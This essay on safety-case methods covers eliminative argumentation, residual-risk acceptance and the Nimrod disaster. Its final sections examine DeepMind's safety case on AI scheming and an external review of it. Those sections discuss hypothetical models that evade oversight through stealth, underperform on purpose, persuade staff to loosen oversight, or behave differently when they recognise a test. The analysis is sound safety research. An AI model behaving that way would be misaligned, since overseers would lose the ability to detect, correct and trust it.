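In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, turned this idea, called eliminative induction, into a method for assurance cases called eliminative argumentation. Engineers who use it list the reasons a system might be unsafe and try to eliminate them one by one. In this method, a successful test counts only if it eliminates a particular doubt. After hundreds of successful clamp tests with clean tubing, another one adds almost nothing, but a test with dried sugar on the clamp could add a lot.

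Goodenough and colleagues apply the method to a keypad for entering the settings of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs of user trials contain no errors. There are six doubts about this evidence:

| Doubt | Status |
|---|---|
| The experts reviewed an old design | Eliminated |
| The review process was deficient | Eliminated |
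| Somebody recorded the logs inaccurately | Eliminated |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Eliminated |
| The users in the trials were atypical | Remains |
| The conditions of the trials were atypical | Remains |

If four of six identified reasons for doubting a claim have been eliminated, confidence in the claim is 4|6, read as "four out of six". This is called a Baconian probability, but it is not a probability in the ordinary sense and should not be treated as a fraction.

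Suppose the pump manufacturer has listed ten doubts about its clamp and eliminated eight, so its confidence is 8|10. Suppose also that the remaining two are independent, that either would make the claim false if it were right, and that there are no other doubts. If each has a 1% chance of being right, the claim has about a 98% chance of being true. If each has a 50% chance, the claim has only a 25% chance of being true, but the confidence is still 8|10.

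The count also depends on how finely the engineers divide their doubts. They could replace one eliminated doubt about tubing with 11 eliminated doubts, one for each size of tube. Confidence would then go from 8|10 to 18|20, though they had learned nothing new. Even 10|10 would mean only that they had eliminated every doubt on their list, and a team could reach 1|1 by listing a single doubt and eliminating it. Goodenough and colleagues say that the total is not very interesting and that people should look at the doubts that remain. Here the same two remain whether the count is 8|10 or 18|20.

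Engineers also disagree about how much resolving a defeater should raise confidence in an argument, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) explains. Some think it should only restore the confidence they had before anyone raised the doubt, which is how Assurance 2.0 works. Others, including Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, think confidence should end up higher than before because people have identified a reason for doubt and removed it.

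Bayes' theorem suggests a compromise. Suppose reviewers start with a 10% chance that a case contains a serious flaw, and their search would find such a flaw 70% of the time. If they find none, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30) ≈ 3.2%.

If a search would find a serious flaw only 10% of the time when one exists, finding none lowers the chance of such a flaw only from 10% to 9.1%. Confidence in the argument should rise after a search that finds no serious flaw, but the increase depends on how good the search was. Refuting twenty trivial doubts should hardly raise it.

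### The Large Hadron Collider

The largest published example of eliminative argumentation concerns the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The collider sends two beams of particles around a 27-kilometre ring. Each beam carries about as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam can damage the machine. The protection system uses about 4,000 monitors to detect stray particles, and after a failure it has 400 microseconds to divert the beams into a block of graphite.

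*Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, describes an assurance case for this system, written from public documents long after CERN had built the system. A doctoral student and three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company, did most of the work. Over about three months, they spent 92 working days producing a diagram with 509 elements, including 146 claims and 105 defeaters.

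One claim is that a request to divert the beams will reach the equipment within 100 microseconds. A defeater is that damage to a transmission line could block the request. CERN's designers had dealt with this by making the line carry a continuous signal while it is safe to run. If the line breaks, the signal stops, and the equipment treats that as a request to divert the beams.

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) reports that three senior CERN experts reviewed the work and accepted 104 of the 105 defeaters as relevant. They already knew about 94 of these, and the public documents covered them at least partly. The documents did not detail the other ten.

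Millet and colleagues called those ten "unmitigated risks", but Viger and colleagues say only that the experts confirmed that the doubts were relevant and that the public documents did not detail them. CERN may have safeguards it has not described publicly, so the study does not show that the collider faced ten uncontrolled dangers.

The team had missed six relevant defeaters. It had dismissed two as irrelevant and written three as ordinary claims. The sixth, that the system might process the beam's energy incorrectly, was entirely new. Viger and colleagues calculate that the team found 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%. This is a good result, but the 108 include only doubts that the team or the experts thought of. The experts also began from the team's list instead of making their own, which may have drawn their attention to the same parts of the system.

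The defeaters also helped the team connect parts of the argument. Each member had written about a different subsystem. One claimed that absorbers would safely take up stray particles, and the defeater was that the beam might be abnormally dense. The absorbers cannot prevent that, but a different subsystem monitors the beam. The team added six such links between branches, all beneath defeaters. A similar search might have found the pump's masked alarm, which is also an interaction between parts.

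Ninety-two days is very little work for a collider that took ten years to build and whose protection system alone cost roughly $200 million. But the study did not compare eliminative argumentation with other methods, so it does not show whether the same people would have found fewer problems in 92 days of ordinary review or fault analysis.

### What practitioners do

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The most common ways of assessing confidence were review by colleagues, defeaters and checklists. The interviewees preferred these to numerical methods, which concerned them. They also said that assessing confidence took extra work, there was too little guidance, the results were subjective and hard to interpret, and they were not sure they could trust the methods.

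The researchers recruited people through their professional networks, and Diemert works at Critical Systems Labs, which has used eliminative argumentation on many projects. Defeaters may therefore be less common elsewhere. The preference for words over numbers is easier to believe, because many numerical methods produced implausible answers when Graydon and Holloway tested them.

Herd and Heinemann point out that a defeater without numbers either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. Engineers who use only such defeaters can list what might be wrong with a pump, but they need another way to compare a serious doubt with a minor one.

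BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system for safety-critical devices, used eliminative induction for a certification in 2018. Auditors had accepted its earlier assurance cases, prepared without the technique. The company thought that looking for doubts made the new case "more honest", though the technique might not suit someone trying to get an inadequate product certified. This is one company's account of its own work, but it shows a real problem with incentives. A manufacturer that searches hard for defeaters will have more doubts to show a regulator than one that barely looks, so a regulator who penalises long lists of doubts will lead manufacturers to submit shorter ones.

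### Indefeasibility

Since people can always raise another doubt, they need a way to decide when to stop. Assurance 2.0 takes one from the theory of knowledge.

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a person can have a justified, true belief that isn't knowledge. Suppose a nurse reads on the pump's display that the battery is full. The battery is full, but the display froze yesterday. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet she is right only by luck. Some philosophers responded that knowledge requires an *indefeasible* justification, one that no further true information would destroy. The nurse's justification is not indefeasible, because learning that the display froze would destroy it.

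The conclusion of a safety case can be right by luck. The physicists who assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider correctly concluded that it was safe, but part of their argument was flawed. In an assessment of something dangerous, the same flaw could have hidden the risk of a disaster.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a safety case indefeasible if its authors are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Unlike the philosophers' standard, this allows doubts too small to affect the decision. It also depends on people's confidence, whereas the philosophers' standard depends on all the facts, including those nobody knows. The pump's manufacturer could search carefully, become confident that nothing important was missing, and still be wrong about the tubing.

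### Doubts that nobody has imagined

Reasoning by elimination requires a complete list of alternatives. For example, one might argue that either the pump is safe or one of ten defeaters is true, that none of the ten is true, and that the pump is therefore safe. This argument is valid, but its first premise rules out an eleventh defeater. The support for that premise is inductive because it depends on the quality of the search, as does the support for a claim that a hazard list is complete.

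Goodenough and colleagues include this problem in their method. Their argument about the keypad relies on the rule that if the designers have dealt with all the errors anyone has identified, the keypad is safe from design errors. They attach a defeater to the rule, namely that some errors may remain unidentified. This keeps the problem visible but doesn't show how to eliminate it. An argument that the search was thorough would have defeaters of its own. They accept that in principle this could continue forever, and suggest stopping when further doubts no longer seem credible.

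Philosophers of science raise the same difficulty about scientific theories. UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), a talk abstract, notes that influential arguments by elimination have failed because of alternatives nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of without imagining others that fitted the evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted.

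One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that parts of a parent's body send out tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form similar parts in the child. On Stanford's account, Darwin did not seriously consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. The evidence available to Darwin did not rule out this explanation.

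Stanford is mainly concerned with fundamental theories about things people cannot observe directly. A pump is an easier subject, because people designed it and hospitals have used similar ones for decades. Most defeaters for a new pump will therefore resemble problems somebody has already seen, and a search of recalls and complaints should find many of them. Stanford's argument is stronger for a new kind of system, whose designers have little experience of how it fails. For a familiar product, the manufacturer can check how often its earlier hazard lists were incomplete, much as Stanford looks at the history of science.

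Language models may help people to think of more defeaters. Viger and colleagues cite their own study of six assurance cases, in which engineers who used a model's suggestions identified a broader range of doubts. Using models to raise doubts is probably safer than using them to write supporting arguments, because an invented doubt wastes some of the engineers' time, but an invented supporting argument could give them false confidence. Other researchers found that models produce defeaters similar to those that people find. This suggests that the models' doubts are sensible, but similar defeaters do little to help people find the ones they miss.

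Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility the "stopping condition" for writing and assessing a case, so they can reply that it was never meant to provide certainty. According to the 2024 report on defeaters, nobody can ever declare a hazard analysis perfect. Engineers have to stop somewhere, and it is reasonable to stop when they no longer expect a further search to change the decision.

This answers the objection that they demand the impossible, but it does not tell engineers when to stop searching. A team may feel confident because it has searched well, or because it is tired and close to launch. Telling these apart requires evidence about the search, such as the rate at which reviewers find new defeaters. If they found twenty in the first week and one in the fourth, the search may be nearly complete, or the reviewers may have run out of ideas.

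A better check is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 serious defeaters, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the serious defeaters, there are about 25 in total. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two remain unfound.

This calculation assumes that the teams' lists are independent and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. But some defeaters are harder for everyone to imagine, just as some inputs caused many of the 27 versions of one program to fail together, so more than two probably remain. If both teams consist of pump engineers, they may agree closely and both overlook the tubing. A chemist's list would probably overlap less with the engineers' list, which would give a higher and more accurate estimate.

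## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A search for defeaters usually leaves some doubts that nobody has refuted or repaired. Somebody then has to decide whether people may use the system anyway.

### From a list of doubts to a decision

The steps below combine requirements from several methods and standards and apply them to the doubt about whether dried sugar could keep the hypothetical pump's clamp from closing. The manufacturer has limited the risk from residual doubts to 5 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour of use.

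1. *List the doubts.* The manufacturer writes down each residual doubt and the claims it affects.
2. *Estimate the risk from each.* The engineers think there is a 5% chance that sugar jams the clamps. At worst, this would cause one serious injury in 50,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The risk from the doubt is 0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ per hour.
3. *Compare it with the limit.* The risk is twice the limit, so the manufacturer can't accept the doubt as it stands.
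4. *Reduce what exceeds the limit.* The engineers test clamps coated with dried sugar. The tests would reveal a problem 99% of the time if there were one, and they reveal none. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that sugar jams the clamps falls from 5% to about 0.05%, and the risk falls to about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the clamps had jammed, the doubt would have become a known hazard, and the pump would have needed a better clamp.
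5. *Add up what remains.* Many small risks can exceed the limit together.
6. *Accept the total.* A named person with the authority to do so signs for it.
7. *Monitor the assumptions.* Once hospitals use the pump, the manufacturer checks whether clamps are jamming and whether nurses are still close enough to hear the alarms.

For the first step, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants an assurance case to report deficiencies both in a system's known performance, such as a clamp that leaks a few drops, and in the evidence about it, such as a clamp that nobody has tested with sugar.

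*SMP11. Hazard Log*, guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), says that a hazard log should show what decisions people took, when and why. For each hazard, the log should contain either a recommendation for further action or a formal record that someone has accepted the remaining risk. The MOD's *SMP02. Safety Committee* says that the person who chairs a project's safety committee should hold formally delegated responsibility for safety, with a letter setting out the scope of that responsibility. The committee cannot make safety decisions unless the design organisation, a customer representative and the author of the safety case report are also present.

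### Four levels of residual risk

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual risks in Assurance 2.0 into four levels.

| Level | Meaning | Example from the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt poses a risk above the threshold | Sugar on the clamp, before the tests |
| Minor | One doubt poses a risk below the threshold, but many like it could exceed the threshold together | Sugar on the clamp, after the tests |
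| Manageable | A group of minor risks is below the threshold in total | Ten doubts of about that size |
| Negligible | Many doubts of a similar kind are trivial even in total | Warnings from a code checker about programming style |

Developers have to eliminate each significant doubt or mitigate the risk it poses. At the final assessment, the only residual doubts should be negligible ones and minor ones that are manageable as a group.

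*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), a two-page summary by Bloomfield and Rushby, is stricter and says that developers eliminate all but negligible risks. Taken literally, this would stop a manufacturer from accepting ten minor doubts whose total was well below the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the summary as a memory aid, so the longer account is probably the better guide.

### What adding up assumes

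A code checker leaves some questions for people to settle by hand, and Bloomfield and Rushby write that "10 might be OK, but not 100".

The pump's limit gives the same result. Ten doubts at 10⁻⁸ per hour add up to 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A hundred add up to 10⁻⁶, twice the limit, though each one passes by itself. If manufacturers didn't have to add up the doubts, they could get any doubt accepted by dividing it into smaller ones. The original doubt about sugar was too large at 10⁻⁶, but a hundred doubts about a hundred sugary drugs might each have passed.

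The risks can be added even if the doubts are not independent. Suppose each of the hundred doubts has a 1% chance of being right and, if right, adds 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. If the doubts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is right, and on average one will be. If they all depend on the same mistake, there is a 99% chance that none is right and a 1% chance that all are, which would add 10⁻⁴ injuries per hour. The average increase is 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour in both cases. But a regulator may worry more about a 1% chance of a very dangerous pump than about a likely small increase in risk, so the manufacturer should also report which doubts have a common cause.

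Addition does assume that each doubt would do the same harm whether or not the others were right. Suppose the pump has a filter that traps air after the detector, and engineers have a 1% doubt about each safeguard. Either one protects the patient by itself, so an assessor who considers the doubts separately will put the risk from each at zero. If both safeguards fail, the pump causes 10⁻⁴ injuries per hour. With independent doubts, the risk is

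0.01 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

If milky drugs defeat both safeguards, so that the two doubts are right or wrong together, it is

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

This is twice the limit, from two doubts that each seemed to add nothing.

The harms must also be comparable. The total excludes unlisted doubts, so a manufacturer whose earlier lists often proved incomplete should aim for a total well below its limit.

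### A separate argument about confidence

Engineers can argue in words that a doubt is acceptable instead of calculating the risk it poses. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose a method for this, developed at the universities of York and Virginia. They think safety cases often mix two arguments, one that a system's hazards are under control and one that readers should trust the first argument. People writing safety cases include anything that might be relevant to safety, so the case becomes long and rambling, and its weaknesses are hard to see.

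A safety case can separate the safety argument from the confidence argument. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, while the confidence argument explains why people should believe the safety argument. Any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence is an "assurance deficit", so an identified deficit that remains is a residual doubt.

Safety case developers mark every link in the safety argument that readers would otherwise have to take on trust. A link may connect subclaims or evidence to a claim, or connect the argument to something it assumes, such as a list of hazards. For each link, the confidence argument has to show that there are good grounds for believing it, that the developers have identified the assurance deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable.

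A safety engineer can justify accepting a deficit by arguing either that evidence against the claim probably doesn't exist or that the rest of the safety argument depends little on the point in doubt. In an insulin pump example, one deficit is that a word processor may have corrupted the document describing the pump's design. This deficit may be acceptable either because nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor or because tests of the actual pump would probably expose an error in the document.

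If a deficit is not acceptable, the developers have four options. For the doubt about sugar, the manufacturer could:

- change the system, for example by adding a mechanical flow limiter
- restrict its use, by telling hospitals not to use the pump for sugar solutions
- add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, such as records from a similar clamp already in service
- strengthen the confidence argument, by extending the clamp tests to cover dried sugar.

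The first two limit the harm if the doubt is right, while the others help to find out whether it is.

Judging by the word processor example, a full confidence argument could also take a lot of work, since a large case has hundreds of links. Hawkins and colleagues accept that covering every link may be impractical, and suggest giving priority to those that matter most for reducing risk. They also recommend checking whether several lines of argument share the same deficit. In their preliminary experience, separating the safety and confidence arguments makes both clearer and the safety argument smaller, but they do not test whether it helps reviewers find more mistakes.

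Engineers could go on collecting evidence forever, so Hawkins and colleagues propose tolerating a deficit once the effort spent on it is proportionate to the risk. British law already applies a similar test to hazards.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually describe this as reducing risk to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The main precedent is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner who died when an unsupported section of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution that costs slightly more than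 its benefits seem to be worth is therefore still required.

In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive published rough limits to go with the test. It suggested that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, was generally unacceptable. A risk below about one in a million was broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk was tolerable only if it was ALARP.

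Meeting a numerical limit is not always enough. Suppose the pump's total remaining risk, from known hazards and doubts together, is 2 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, which meets the hospital's limit. A thousand pumps that each run for 5,000 hours a year will run for 50 million hours in ten years and cause about ten serious injuries. A flow limiter that halved the risk would prevent five of them. At £30 per pump, it would cost £6,000 for each injury prevented, and the manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving it out. At £30,000 per pump, it would cost £6 million for each injury prevented, and the manufacturer could probably argue that this was grossly disproportionate.

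The same reasoning applies to doubts, except that a test, unlike a flow limiter, makes pumps safer only if it reveals a problem that somebody then repairs. The value of a test is therefore the chance of finding a problem multiplied by the harm the repair would prevent. A doubt that adds 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour adds about half an injury over 50 million hours. If a £2,000 test would resolve the doubt and any fault would be cheap to repair, the manufacturer should do the test, even though the doubt is far below the limit. It could reasonably refuse to spend £2 million on an investigation that would probably leave the doubt about as large as before.

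### What the standards require

ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, gives the usual definition of residual risk. It defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Because those values can change, a risk can become intolerable even if the product stays the same. The guide also advises against describing products as "safe", because readers may think this means free of all risk.

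ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, would require the pump's manufacturer to make two judgements. First, the manufacturer compares each residual risk with criteria it set in advance. If a risk does not meet them and cannot practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may still accept it by showing that the medical benefits outweigh it. Second, the manufacturer weighs the overall residual risk against the benefits of the device, so that many small risks are not accepted merely because each one is small. The standard does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. If the manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of some harm, it has to list the possible consequences and take them into account, which is useful for doubts that nobody can quantify.

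The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Assessors combine an accident's severity and probability to assign one of four risk levels. The next table shows who may accept each level and which probabilities lead to it when an accident could kill someone. It is based on *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), a presentation on the standard's definitions.

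| Risk level | Probability of a fatal accident | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | Frequent, probable or occasional | Component Acquisition Executive, the senior acquisition official of a military department or agency |
| Serious | Remote | Program Executive Officer, who oversees a group of programs |
| Medium | Improbable | Program manager |
| Low | None (a potentially fatal hazard never rates as low) | Program manager |

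The standard, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, requires a representative of the system's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. If accident reports or users' experience later show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, someone must accept the revised risk.

The previous edition of the standard used the term "residual mishap risk", but its successor dropped it. Rodriguez gives two reasons. The term implied that people needed to accept a risk only once, after all mitigation. Since 2007, however, the Department of Defense has required acceptance before any exposure to a known hazard, including during tests. The term also encouraged people to "close" hazards and stop looking for ways to reduce the risk. Developers using Assurance 2.0 could easily make a similar mistake if they stopped thinking about residual doubts after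 the final assessment.

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance, while the American standard requires a more senior person to accept a larger risk. Each approach has a weakness that the other partly corrects. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can choose lenient criteria. Under the American standard, a program manager can avoid asking a superior by rating a risk as medium instead of serious, and could accept a hundred medium risks one at a time without anyone considering the total. All three documents are mainly about hazards, so their users still have to work out what harm each doubt about an argument could lead to.

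The American rules may change. In 2024 a working group was due to recommend whether to revise, cancel or partly replace the standard, according to a presentation published by the National Defense Industrial Association.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a pipe carrying hot air from the engines. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he put the temperature of such pipes at 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression.

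The Nimrod already had a safety case, which engineers had prepared between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and the MOD's Nimrod project team did the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review's executive summary describes failures at almost every step of the acceptance process:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, known as H73, was both.
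- At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left in this state.
- The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them.
- The project team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not.

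Some of the evidence was also wrong, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several errors. According to the safety case, the area around the pipe had fire detection and suppression, but it had neither. The pipe was supposed to be hot only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight. The safety case put the likelihood of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the aircraft in operation had about one leak a fortnight.

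Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This inductive argument was weak because the aircraft and its use had changed. Engineers had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, the fleet was ageing, and it was flying more demanding operations. The record also contained warnings, including the rupture of a hot-air pipe on another Nimrod in November 2004.

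Making the argument deductive would not by itself have prevented any of this, because the premise that engineers had dealt with every hazard was false. Anyone could have discovered this by counting the open hazards in the reports.

### When the analysis becomes paperwork

Haddon-Cave thought safety cases in the British armed forces had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they had perhaps never seen, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the conclusions were true. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write its safety case, and few people there knew it existed. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

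Haddon-Cave points out that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector testified there that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice.

Residual risk analysis is open to the same objection. Engineers can fill in a likelihood and a consequence for every doubt, add up the results and get approval without learning anything about the system. If they know that a doubt will be accepted at 10⁻⁸, they may choose that figure. Seeing a hundred such figures may then make a manager more confident without giving them a better reason to be.

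Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the MOD keep them, with several changes:

- The armed forces and their regulator should write and maintain the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft.
- Each type of aircraft should have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks.
- The cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.
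- They should be called "risk cases", as a reminder that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety.

Haddon-Cave also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and should say where more work is needed. He later told the *Piper 25* oil and gas conference that the government had accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. The new name doesn't seem to have lasted, since the Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses the term "safety case".

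Involving the people who repaired the aircraft would probably have helped, because they knew how often the fuel couplings leaked. Moving the work in-house is less certain to help, because the MOD's own team classified H73 as tolerable, and people who work with an aircraft every day can also come to believe that it is safe anyway. The manual therefore stresses Kelly's point that a safety case needs somebody skilled at challenging it as well as somebody skilled at writing it.

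One disaster cannot show how well safety cases work in general. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* objects that a critique of safety cases gave too much attention to the Nimrod disaster and too little to writers who have described the benefits. But it concedes that there is no rigorous evidence of how effective safety cases are, because major accidents are rare and many factors influence them.

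Regulators can check whether an acceptance decision is well founded by picking a few accepted doubts at random, asking the person who signed for them to explain the estimates, and comparing those estimates with service records. On the Nimrod, comparing the estimated rate of fuel leaks with the maintenance records would have shown, before the aircraft caught fire, that the estimate was wrong.

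## Residual risk in safety cases for AI models

Unlike the Nimrod, a newly trained AI model has no service record and no design drawing for its developer to consult. Companies train general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, on vast amounts of data. Because they don't choose each ability individually, they run tests after training to find out what the models can do.

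Formal proof offers little help because nobody has specified what counts as an acceptable response to every request a general-purpose model might receive. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would also need a model of the world. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also expect formal methods to be difficult to apply to such complex neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for much simpler software.

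Safety cases for AI models rely mostly on tests, expert opinion and analogy, all of which are inductive. The steps that build on this evidence can still be deductive, and Google DeepMind arranged them that way in 2025.

### DeepMind's inability argument

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with what the developer intended. Because it is very hard to show that a model has no such aims, they argued that even if Gemini had them, it lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm. This inability argument involves two capabilities, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without alerting the people and software that oversee the model. Situational awareness is knowledge of the model's own circumstances, such as where it is running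 and who is watching, and the ability to use that knowledge.

The argument goes like this:

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The argument is validly deduced from two premises. The model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth and situational awareness, and it does not have both, so it could not cause severe harm.

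Both premises rest on induction. The first is based partly on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The premise is therefore partly a claim about how well DeepMind supervises its models, although it looks like a general claim about harm. The second premise generalises from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to whatever the model might do inside the company.

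The word "or" makes the second premise easier to defend. If DeepMind were 90% confident that Gemini lacked stealth and 90% confident that it lacked situational awareness, and the doubts were independent, it could be 99% confident that Gemini lacked at least one.

The authors expected the case to hold for Gemini's immediate successors for about four months, so it does not cover DeepMind's current models. Developers also work hard to give new models better planning and more awareness of their surroundings, because these abilities make the models more useful. Unlike a pump manufacturer after certification, they are therefore working to improve the same abilities that the safety case assumes are limited.

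### The outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that used Assurance 2.0 to examine the argument. Six reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which explained what it meant by the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. To counter confirmation bias, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe.

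They began by attacking the first premise, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, a single change accepted through the normal process caused the damage, and nobody had to hide anything.

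CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The reviewers set their own threshold because DeepMind had not said how much harm counts as severe. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's reasoning was about deliberate harm. They are still relevant because controls that let a damaging mistake through would probably also let through a deliberate change that looked like one.

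The reviewers also questioned whether a model needs both capabilities to do harm. Somebody might give a stealthy model the facts it would otherwise have to work out, and a model with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either capability can be enough, the first premise has to become "H implies S *or* A", and DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both. With the same illustrative figures, confidence would fall from 99% to 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%. No test of stealth or awareness can rule out the reviewers' scenarios in which an employee carelessly gives a model far too much access, because the model then needs neither capability to do harm.

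The reviewers weighed the evidence for the second premise using Assurance 2.0's method. They rated it moderate for the claim that Gemini lacked the two capabilities on the tasks DeepMind tested, and weak for the claim that it lacked them in deployment. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks depended on noticing that a configuration file needed changing, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model might also fail such a task because it is bad at using tools. DeepMind had mostly tested the model by itself, but its staff might use it with memory, company documents and other software, which could supply some of what it lacked.

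They gave no numerical estimates, because the probabilities they needed were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Weighing the evidence this way made them think harder about it, but they found the results "not directly useful", even though one of them, Bloomfield, had helped to invent Assurance 2.0.

The review lists 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, ten of which DeepMind had already named. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that people might oversee AI less closely than they oversee employees, and that the model might have underperformed on purpose. It said the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but DeepMind had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Without that estimate and explanation, nobody can assign the doubts to Assurance 2.0's four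 levels of residual risk.

The reviewers gave DeepMind credit for naming ten objections to its own argument, which is unusually candid. They praised the clear structure and thoughtful tests, and commended its decision to publish the tests. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

The reviewers were also unsure what purpose the case served. DeepMind's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests that it played a part in the decision to release the model. But the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. A research paper can reasonably leave ten doubts open for others to work on. The reviewers applied the stricter standard for a deployment case, which must explain what happens to people if one of those doubts is right.

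Their findings concern the published argument, and DeepMind may have had risk assessments that it did not publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read an internal report by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions. The DeepMind reviewers could publish without permission but saw only public material. A regulator would want reviewers to have both the internal documents and the freedom to publish, at least in summary.

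### When a model recognises a test

A test of an AI model supports a claim about its use only with the side-claim that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. The pump's engineers need a similar side-claim for their clamp, but they only have to consider physical differences between the test bench and the ward, such as dried sugar. An AI model can sometimes tell whether it is being tested, and it may then behave differently.

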